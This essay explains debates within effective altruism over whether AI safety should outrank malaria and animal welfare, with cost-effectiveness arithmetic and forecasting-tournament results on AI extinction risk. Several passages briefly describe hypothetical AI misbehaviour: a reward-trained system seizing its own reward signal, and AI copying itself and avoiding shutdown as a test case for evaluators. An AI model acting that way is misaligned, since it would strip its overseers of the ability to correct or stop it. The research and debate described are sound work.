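# Whether effective altruists should put AI safety first, and whether their disagreement is a split

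## Effective altruism, its causes, and how AI risk entered them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. People who share that aim can still disagree about how to achieve it. For example, two friends might each give away a tenth of their income. One buys bed nets that protect families in sub-Saharan Africa from malaria. The other funds researchers in AI safety, the technical and policy work that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Each believes the other is sincere but thinks the other's money would do more good elsewhere.

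Some people have been unsure which cause to put first. *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup*, the record of a call in October 2012, lists a mathematician from Berkeley who was "confused" about whether to put effort into reducing existential risk or into something like the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential.

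### Where the movement came from

The moral argument for effective altruism is older than the movement. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces EA's intellectual roots to him. According to a 2022 Vox history of the movement, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whom Singer's work had unsettled, later came across Disease Control Priorities, a project that grew out of a 1993 World Bank report and compared health programmes by the years of life they could save. The best programmes did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst. At that ratio, $50,000 spent on the best programme saves ten times as many years of life as $50 million spent on the worst, so the choice of programme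 can matter far more than the amount given.

Several organisations grew up around this idea. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches charities and recommends those that do the most good per dollar; by 2011 it had settled on global health charities working in sub-Saharan Africa. Giving What We Can, which Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and the student Ben Todd started in 2011, advises people on how to do good with their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as the legal home of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, both Oxford groups, and went on to run conferences and support local groups. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a GiveWell project. Most of the money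 it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruists start with cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as malaria or AI risk, to decide where effort does most good. Most advice to donors starts instead from a cause they already care about. Cause prioritisation only makes sense for someone with a degree of cause neutrality, a willingness to support whichever cause comes out best. In The Standard, Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who defends effective altruism, names its three big causes today as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and calls the last the most controversial. Global catastrophic risk includes AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics.

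The usual comparison rests on scale, neglectedness and tractability: how much good solving the problem would do, how little money and effort it already gets, and how far extra effort would shift it. Effective altruists often write this as a product:

*good per extra dollar = scale (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × tractability (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × neglectedness (% more resources per extra dollar)*

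Suppose that ending disease A would do ten times as much good as ending disease B, but A already gets a hundred times as much money. Suppose also that a 1 per cent rise in spending on either disease would eliminate the same fraction of it. A thousand dollars would then be a hundred times as large a share of B's budget as of A's, and would do ten times as much good spent on B as on A, even though A is a much bigger problem.

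Trials and mortality figures provide fairly good estimates of these quantities for malaria, but for AI each one is a judgement. Scale depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight one gives to people in the distant future.

### The rationalists and their critic

AI risk came into effective altruism from a neighbouring community, whose members came to call themselves rationalists. They were people interested in reasoning well who gathered online during the 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. His organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), worked on how to make sure that a very powerful AI system has objectives that match human values, which became known as the value alignment problem. The rationalists also shared an essay by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom,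 who argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good because so many people might live in the future. The broader view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority was later called longtermism.

Karnofsky met members of this community in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and spent the next several years as a friendly but stubborn critic. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he granted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he said that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

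Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) made the full case against the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which raised three objections. First, he supposed that the institute had everything it hoped for, including a superhuman AI, a formal proof that its goals were "Friendly", and a hundred of the world's best people to check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Second, he objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, a system that works out which action scores best and carries it out. Most ordinary software is a tool, which works out the best action and displays it. Google Maps, for example, ranks the routes and leaves the driver to choose. He thought a tool of superhuman ability would be much safer and could help people work out how to build safe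 agents. Third, he objected that the institute's scenario relied on a sudden jump to general AI, and he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless or irrelevant.

He also rejected an argument he often heard from the institute's supporters, that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too. But even at his most sceptical, his objections were to the institute and its theory, and he did not dismiss the cause. He called reducing the risk of human extinction a "relatively high-potential cause" and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for better organisations.

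In the same year, MacAskill noticed effective altruists drifting towards existential risk. *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (MacAskill, 2012), a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, reported a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours. Sixty-one per cent planned to donate to global poverty and 34 per cent, about nine people, to existential risk. In a reply below the post, MacAskill added that people who start thinking about effective altruism seemed fairly often to end up ranking existential risk as the most important cause, or one of the most important. He was well placed to form that impression, but the survey cannot confirm it, because it was tiny and recorded members' plans only once.

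### Why the largest funder changed its mind

Karnofsky described his own conversion in a 2016 memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had assumed that any really important topic attracts a community of experts. So if AI researchers ignored the institute, he thought, it was most likely because they had strong counterarguments and could not be bothered to write them down.

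Karnofsky gradually abandoned that assumption. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning, and got the sense that their colleagues were uninterested in the topic or wary of it, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as the institute, but more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally convinced him that no field of expertise on the question existed and that he had misinterpreted the silence about it.

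This is a good reason to stop counting experts' silence against the risk, but a much weaker reason to believe the risk is real. Karnofsky conceded in his memo that the matter was "far from a settled case". He also disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He judged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, though a less charitable reader might think it played a larger one.

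Open Philanthropy then made AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky argued the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three headings but calling scale "importance". On importance, he defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. But he thought the stakes were so high that even a modest probability put AI ahead of the American policy causes Open Philanthropy had looked at. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working to reduce the risks, and he knew of no large private funder besides Elon Musk.

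His biggest reservation had been about tractability. He worried that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that research on today's methods might have no bearing on it. The 20-year estimate weakened that worry, since systems built so soon might well resemble current ones. He had also heard about technical problems that people could start on immediately, such as how to keep a system trained on rewards from seizing control of its own reward signal.

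Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his shift from sceptic to advocate had been "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk.

The early grants were cautious. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* describes a 2015 grant of $1,186,000 towards the institute's round of AI research proposals. MIRI, the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, received $500,000 in 2016 despite what Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* calls "strong reservations" about its research, and then $3.75 million over three years. By far the largest of these grants went to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which received $30 million over three years and gave Karnofsky a board seat, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy also continued to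 support other causes, and its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* forecast at least $10 million each for farm animal welfare, biosecurity and criminal justice reform.

### A cause without an older movement behind it

Global health and animal welfare had their own professions and campaigners before effective altruism began. The World Bank was comparing health programmes by cost-effectiveness 14 years before GiveWell opened, and Britain's Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals was founded in 1824. Effective altruists brought these fields money and a stricter test of results.

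Effective altruists supplied a good part of the AI safety field. Karnofsky observed in 2016 that most of the organisations trying to reduce the risks had ties to the EA community, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. The Singularity Institute is older than the phrase "effective altruism", so the rationalists could fairly claim a movement of their own, though a very small one. If effective altruists had lost interest in AI safety in 2016, much of the field would have disappeared, whereas health ministries and aid agencies would have continued to fight malaria without them. How closely the cause is tied to effective altruism therefore matters more for AI safety than for malaria nets.

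### The bait-and-switch charge

While insiders shifted their money and attention towards AI, much of what effective altruists told the public was still about poverty. Some critics call this deliberate. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, an opinion piece in Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the founders planned from the start to attract people with global poverty and then steer them towards AI. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing EA" from a "core EA" concerned with existential risk.

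Weiss-Blatt has collected quotations that are awkward for the movement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be EA's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" struck people at once as good. Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, wrote that year that even supporters of AI charities like himself agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Some newcomers noticed a gap between the outward message and the core's views. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and was glad to find people working on the far future, said the gap reminded him, "with some exaggeration", of a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, a former community organiser, felt that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. These are individual impressions chosen by a hostile writer, but they come from people inside the movement who had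 no obvious reason to invent them.

Effective altruists published a good deal under their own names that counts against the charge. GiveWell discussed AI on its blog in 2010. An early *EA Handbook* included a chapter on preventing human extinction, which Singer co-wrote, a few pages after GiveWell's case for giving overseas. The movement's public website carried Dewey's (2017) talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, which described Open Philanthropy's work on the subject.

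The claim that there was a plan from the first day is also hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's public refusal, over several years, to back the Singularity Institute. He ran the movement's largest funder. Techdirt's conclusion quotes MacAskill as writing in 2012 that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation", but it omits the condition that begins the sentence, "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously". The article quotes the sentence more fully earlier on. MacAskill wrote it in brackets at the end of a reply about whether saving lives in poor countries does harm by increasing meat-eating, and his main point was that saving those lives is still good.

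On this evidence, the public message did differ from the priorities of many insiders, some prominent people thought this wise, and some recruits felt misled. The evidence that the founders plotted it is weak. This is hard to judge partly because someone who joined for malaria nets and was later persuaded about AI looks, from outside, much like someone who had AI in mind all along.

By 2022 longtermism was plainly visible in effective altruism. Years earlier, a writer on GiveWell's blog had accepted that "the bulk of our impact may come from effects on future generations", and said that without this view he would probably favour aid to the poor. In 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism aimed at general readers. Vox put the resources behind effective altruism at roughly $26.6 billion and reported that the movement's priorities were moving from poverty and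 factory farming towards existential risk. The Vox reporter recalled that in about 2015 the organisers of an EA conference could not afford his flight. In 2021 the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised almost all his wealth to EA causes, offered between 10 and 25 effective altruists travel to the Bahamas, up to six months' housing and $10,000 each.

In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and he lost the fortune he had promised. On November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and advanced AI became a common topic of conversation.

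## How a forecast about AI changes the ranking of causes

In 2023 a user posting as Phib argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that a good part of the movement was planning as if advanced AI were not on its way. Phib had come across effective altruism at college in about 2019, dismissed AI safety at first and later taken an operations job in the field. They saw a "schism" between people who worked on AI and everyone else, but admitted in the comments that they had overgeneralised and had too little evidence for the word. They were also tentative about the rest of the argument, beginning the post with "I probably do not know what I am talking about" and hoping that readers would correct their mistakes.

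### The argument from short timelines

In this debate a person's timelines are their probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. Phib's were short, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive within about 20 years.
2. It will then either kill everyone or solve the problems that people in other causes are working on.
3. People can influence which of these happens, and they have to do it now.
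4. Therefore any plan for the next few decades that takes no account of AI is flawed.

None of this depends on caring about distant generations. Most people alive today can expect to be alive in 20 years, so an AI that arrived by then would kill them or transform their lives. Phib concluded that AI risk did not belong under longtermism, and wrote that even for someone concerned only with the near term "it seems nothing matters except AI". They almost immediately softened this to say that AI matters far more than anything else.

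The argument depends on what "transformative AI" means. Phib had in mind something like a machine that is better than people at everything, including AI research and improving itself. Karnofsky's 2016 definition required only a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which left much of the world poor for well over a century. AI could meet that definition without ending malaria or closing any factory farms. Premise 2 requires the much more powerful machine Phib had in mind, so a forecast that the weaker kind of AI will arrive soon does little to support the premise.

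Phib listed several ways the argument might fail. AI might develop more slowly, as it did during the "AI winters", periods in the twentieth century when progress stalled and funding dried up. People who work on AI safety chose the field because they think AI is risky, so their agreement that it is risky is weak evidence. AI might also arrive soon and turn out to be harmless, in which case Phib thought effective altruists should commit fully to building it, since it would be so good at solving problems. Or the only safe course might be to stop developing AI, and then nobody could count on it to solve the other problems. Phib also worried that posts like this one might add to the hype and draw more people into building AI.

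Much of the case for other causes would return if advanced AI arrived slowly or its development stopped permanently. AI would still be the top priority if it turned out to be harmless, but the work would shift from preventing a disaster to bringing about its benefits sooner.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the post. Phib was wary of calling people to action "without even providing something to do", and wondered whether funders should save their money for the last couple of years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work). Premises 1 and 2 are claims about scale, and both could be true even if another million dollars for AI safety achieved nothing. Ranking causes also requires an estimate of what extra money would do.

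### How much would AI safety work have to achieve?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1 million spent on malaria saves 200 lives, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that every life counts the same. The expected death toll from AI is then 800 million. To match the malaria work, $1 million of AI safety work has to prevent 200 of those expected deaths, which means removing one part in 4 million of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent, the expected toll is 8 million and the same money has to remove one part in 40,000. The general rule is:

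*share of the risk to remove = lives the money would save elsewhere ÷ (chance of catastrophe × number of people who would die)*

Real estimates for malaria change the answer only a little. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life in 2022–24 at $5,500 for mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation and $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, which children take during the four months when infection is most common. GiveWell's newer *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029 will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

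| Malaria work | Cost per life saved | Lives saved per $1 million | Share of a 10% AI risk to remove | Share of a 0.1% AI risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | $5,000 | 200 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| Nets, 2022–24 average | $5,500 | 182 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 44,000 |
| Seasonal medicine, 2022–24 average | $4,000 | 250 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| Nets in the Congo, 2027–29 | about $4,100 | about 243 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33,000 |

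Choosing a different malaria programme changes the break-even point by less than half, whereas assuming a 0.1 per cent risk from AI instead of a 10 per cent risk changes it a hundredfold. People who have thought hard about AI disagree about the risk by at least that factor.

Fractions this small are easier to judge across a whole field's spending. Suppose $10 billion of AI safety work removed one hundredth of the risk, so that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell to 9.9 per cent. Each million dollars would then remove a millionth of the risk, which is more than four times as good as buying nets at $5,500 per life saved. If the same $10 billion removed one hundredth of a 0.1 per cent risk, nets would be about 23 times better. Someone could therefore agree with AI safety researchers about what share of the risk their work removes and still give to malaria charities, because they think the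 risk was small already.

The calculation also assumes that AI safety work helps. Some people who worried about AI risk went on to found or fund AI companies, and they may have brought dangerous AI closer. Suppose a million dollars has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 2 per cent of that amount. If the risk is 10 per cent, a success would have to remove one part in 88,000 of it to match spending the money on bed nets, instead of the one part in 4.4 million needed if the work were certain to help.

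Nobody can run a trial to see whether a grant cut the risk of extinction by one part in a million. How much that should count against AI safety work depends partly on a donor's attitude to risk. A donor who counts years of life instead of lives would also set a higher bar for AI safety work, because malaria mostly kills young children. But at a 10 per cent risk, the bar is so low that someone who accepts the estimate and thinks the work helps at all will find it hard to rank malaria first on expected lives saved alone.

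### Does AI make other work pointless?

Bed nets would still save lives even if AI safety work saved more lives per dollar. Phib's argument also suggests the stronger claim that AI will eliminate most of the value of other work, either by killing the people that work helped or by making the work unnecessary.

When a project's benefits arrive can matter more than which cause it serves. The prospect of extinction reduces the expected benefit of saving a life today by relatively little. Suppose a bed net would give a child 60 more years of life, but there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies in year 10. The child's expected gain is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 years. If the chance of extinction were 50 per cent, it would still be 35 years. By contrast, a project whose benefits begin in year 15 loses half its expected value if there is a 50 per cent chance that AI makes it moot by then.

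People who distribute malaria nets seem to have little reason to follow AI forecasts from day to day. When freedomandutility (2022) asked the forum *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone working for the Against Malaria Foundation replied that AGI timelines did not matter to their daily work. That is one person's account, but it fits how nets work, since a net protects a child from the night it is hung and lasts a few years.

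A forecast of early transformative AI (TAI) matters more for deworming. Treating a child for parasitic worms is cheap, and most of the estimated benefit comes decades later, when the child grows up and earns more. GiveWell reduced the value of such future benefits by 4 per cent for each year of delay, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that the world would change too much for its estimates to hold. A 2022 forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that 1.4 points was too little. It used a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of TAI by 2040, then 18 years away. That is 3.8 per cent a year if the chance is the same every year, because (1 − 0.038)^18 is about 0.5. After adding the chance of other upheavals, the post suggested a total rate of 7 per cent, which cut the estimated value of deworming by 45 to 46 per cent. With the median date of 2059 from a survey of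 AI experts, the total rate was about 5 per cent and the cut was 19 per cent.

Readers of the post made two good objections. The first is that AI might take years to change life in the poorest countries after it has transformed the richest, so the yearly chance of its arrival is too high a discount rate. The second is that when GiveWell values saving lives, its discount for AI should include only the chance of extinction, because a child who survives malaria could live to enjoy whatever AI brings.

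A forecast that AI will arrive soon does not automatically favour quick relief over lasting improvement. Suppose painkillers do 5 units of good this year and none afterwards, while schooling for the same money does 1 unit a year for 20 years. Without AI, schooling is four times as good. If each year brings a 3.8 per cent chance that AI ends the benefits of schooling, its expected value falls from 20 units to about 14, which is still well above 5. Painkillers overtake schooling only when the yearly chance reaches about 20 per cent, which means an even chance that AI ends the benefits within roughly three years. A donor who believed that would need a reason to buy painkillers rather than try to influence the AI.

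### What AI could solve

In May 2025, the forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* raised the hopeful half of premise 2 again. A reader, Yarrow, replied that many in the movement already agreed, and that uncertainty about when AGI would arrive was one of the main reasons to keep working on poverty and animal welfare.

A lack of intelligence may also not be the main obstacle to solving these problems. According to GiveWell, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, although a net costs about $6. A better vaccine designed by AI would help a great deal, but people would still have to test, approve and manufacture it, then carry it to villages that today's vaccines do not always reach. Malaria is also one of the easier cases, because no industry would use AI to undermine efforts to control it. With factory farming, animal advocates can use AI to develop cheaper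 meat substitutes, but meat companies can also use it to raise chickens more cheaply and to lobby against welfare laws.

Some effective altruists argue, more cautiously, that AI will change so much that no present plan can be trusted, so other causes should save their money until the new situation is clear. Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction about nuclear weapons in 1951, writing that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would be extinct, back in barbarism or under a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered. One failed prediction does not show that predictions about AI will fail. But if nobody can plan for a world with advanced AI, the same uncertainty affects AI safety research, because much of it uses today's systems and may not apply to later ones.

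A more moderate version is harder to dismiss. AI might cut the expected value of work in other causes by 50 to 90 per cent, which would still justify moving a lot of money. Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which advises effective altruists, answered that no single discount could replace a close look at each project. AI might make work on some problems more valuable, either by making those problems worse or by raising the stakes of present decisions. For instance, making it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon would do far more good if AI could teach people to build one than it does while few people know how.

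She is right that no single percentage applies to every project, but her answer doesn't change the break-even calculation. AI safety work could still save more lives per dollar even if bed nets kept all their value.

### MacAskill on five hundred years in five

In June 2023 another forum user asked how progress in AI should change work on other causes. MacAskill gave the fullest answer, though he called his thoughts "half-baked". He had become considerably more confident that AI would cause explosive economic growth within 20 years. He asked readers to imagine all the technological challenges of the next 500 years arriving in five, so that governments had months or a few years, instead of decades, to respond to each one.

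Under that forecast, several other causes become more urgent. The risk of engineered pandemics rises because biotechnology improves quickly and more people get access to it. Whoever owns the AI might hold almost all economic and military power, so laws about ownership matter a great deal. MacAskill also wanted more work on whether digital beings could have moral status, and on crisis teams and cash reserves for unforeseen threats.

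MacAskill's answer also changes priorities within global health. If growth after AI makes even the poorest much richer, the income gains from today's development projects will be small by comparison. Saving a life becomes more valuable, because the person might live to benefit from much better medicine. MacAskill thought that a child saved from malaria might gain many times more than the 40 or so years of healthy life in a standard estimate. He concluded that funders should favour bed nets over deworming.

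This strengthens the case for bed nets over AI safety less than it might seem to. If people alive today could live for centuries, preventing extinction would also become more valuable, because all 8 billion of them would lose those centuries if humanity went extinct.

MacAskill's 500 years of progress in five is a hundred times the normal speed, and at least one reader found that hard to believe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill later argued for a figure that is easier to defend, roughly a century of progress in a decade, or ten times the normal speed. They expect this once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI systems do not speed up their own improvement. Most of the items on MacAskill's list would still be pressing at that speed.

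By the autumn of 2025, MacAskill had turned the list into a proposal for the whole movement. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), he wanted effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade people. He rejected both the view that effective altruism should fade away as AI safety grows and the view that it should return to its older causes.

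### Global health plans in 2026

The largest funder in the movement now takes AI forecasts into account when it plans its global health giving. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder would raise this year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason was that the funder expected to have much more money for global health in future, so it could afford to spend more now and help charities grow in the meantime. AI was a secondary reason. The funder's leaders differ on AI timelines, but they generally expect that AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it needs less aid.

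Suppose a foundation can earn 5 per cent a year on its money, and there is a 50 per cent chance that in ten years the world will be too rich to need its grants. A dollar kept for ten years grows to $1.63, but because there is only a 50 per cent chance it will still be useful, its expected value is about 81 cents. If grants made now do as much good per dollar as grants made later, the foundation should spend the dollar today.

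Phib's argument implies that short timelines should draw money away from malaria, but in this case they helped persuade Coefficient Giving to spend malaria money sooner. The two conclusions are compatible, because Coefficient Giving was deciding how fast to spend money already set aside for health, and it was expanding its AI work at the same time. Spending faster does mean accepting some less cost-effective grants. This year GiveWell lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from 8 to 6 times its benchmark.

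Coefficient Giving also began paying people to think about what its health programmes should do differently. Deena Mousa, a programme officer there, issued a call for proposals in 2026 that sketched four possible futures:

- AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the hard part becomes approving new treatments and getting them to poor people.
- AI speeds up the design of drugs but not the clinical trials, so trials become the bottleneck.
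- Explosive growth makes it possible to end poverty, but nobody guarantees that the poor get a share.
- AI takes over the factory jobs and remote services through which poor countries have usually grown richer, and they fall further behind.

Each future calls for different preparations. In the two medical futures, starting to build trial sites and regulatory agencies in poor countries now would help, because they take years to set up. If poor countries lose their route to growth, shrinking tax revenues could weaken their health systems, and aid would matter more than it does today. Mousa did not try to say which future was most likely. She wanted the grants to bring new people into the field, and she kept the usual tests of global health work: who benefits, by how much and at what cost.

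In *AI for Health*, Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues looked at AI that health workers can already use. They reviewed 258 organisations in late 2025 and modelled the cost-effectiveness of several ways AI might improve care. A health charity can use such work whatever it believes about AGI, because a tool that helps nurses diagnose patients this year is worth having even if AI never transforms the economy.

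### Animal welfare under short timelines

The case for prioritizing farmed animals depends heavily on whether advanced AI would end factory farming. MacAskill suggested in his 2023 answer that AI would greatly reduce it. He thought today's research on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, looked less promising because he expected AI to perfect the technology soon anyway. He also expected a richer world to find it cheaper to treat animals well.

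Cheap cultivated meat may not be enough to end factory farming. Companies would have to build plants to make it, governments would have to allow its sale, and many people are reluctant to eat it. Advocates also cannot count on help from an AI that does what people want. Most people now buy meat from factory farms, so an AI that served their present preferences could make those farms larger and more efficient.

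That possibility strengthens the case for changing attitudes before advanced AI arrives, especially among politicians and the staff of AI companies. MacAskill thought this work had become more promising because those attitudes might shape how a powerful AI treated animals, and perhaps digital minds, for a very long time. But he also worried that AI would soon give people so much better information and arguments that today's persuasion would have no lasting effect.

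That worry doesn't apply to campaigns that improve conditions within a year or two. If a supermarket stops selling eggs from caged hens next year, the hens benefit straight away, however AI changes farming in 2040.

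## Disagreement about when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it is

Most comparisons between AI safety and other causes need a forecast of when AGI will arrive and another of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it does. People often run the two together. A programmer might expect AGI within five years and think it will be about as dangerous as the internet. Her colleague might expect it in fifty years and think it could easily kill everyone. Roughly:

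*chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 = chance that AGI arrives by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it does*

Suppose the programmer puts these at 95 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so that her total is just under 0.1 per cent. If her colleague's figures are 60 per cent and 50 per cent, his total is 30 per cent. He has the longer timelines, but his estimate of the risk is more than 300 times hers. (The formula leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause.)

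### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast events with few precedents, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

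The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Their error on AI is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than either group did. Their equal accuracy gives no reason to trust one group over the other on extinction, and a good record over three years might not carry over to forecasts about 2100, which nobody can score yet.

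### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and more time. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (the full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) describes a project in which opponents worked together to find out exactly where they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were experts who were worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. They were chosen because they were worried, so their median does not show what AI experts in general believe.

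Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes may owe little to the debate, because many participants did not attribute their new estimates to the arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. However, a forum reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later addressed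 such debates in a peer-reviewed journal.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 per cent.

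An invented case shows why answering one question does so little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees an even chance that testers will find such an AI by 2030. If finding one would raise her estimate to 24 per cent, not finding one should lower it to 16 per cent, because her current estimate should be the average of the two. The same finding might raise a sceptic's estimate fivefold, from 0.12 to 0.6 per cent, but the gap between them would still grow from about 20 percentage points to more than 23.

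The two groups also wanted different evidence, so what settled one group's doubts would often not change the other's views. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human values. The sceptics cared more about lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

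### Where the two groups part

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent, and the concerned group's was 88 per cent. Dividing each group's final estimate of the risk by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

*concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%*

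*sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%*

This is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. But nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and it is large enough to reverse a donor's ranking of causes.

Part of that disagreement is still about timing. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics evidently expected a very long interval between AI that can do most jobs and AI that takes over that role. They also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction and that killing every human would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and they had more confidence in society's response.

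The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a median chance of 40 per cent, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this worry among the sceptics. They are more worried than the figure of 0.12 per cent suggests, but someone who thinks the danger is probably centuries away still has a good reason to help people with malaria first.

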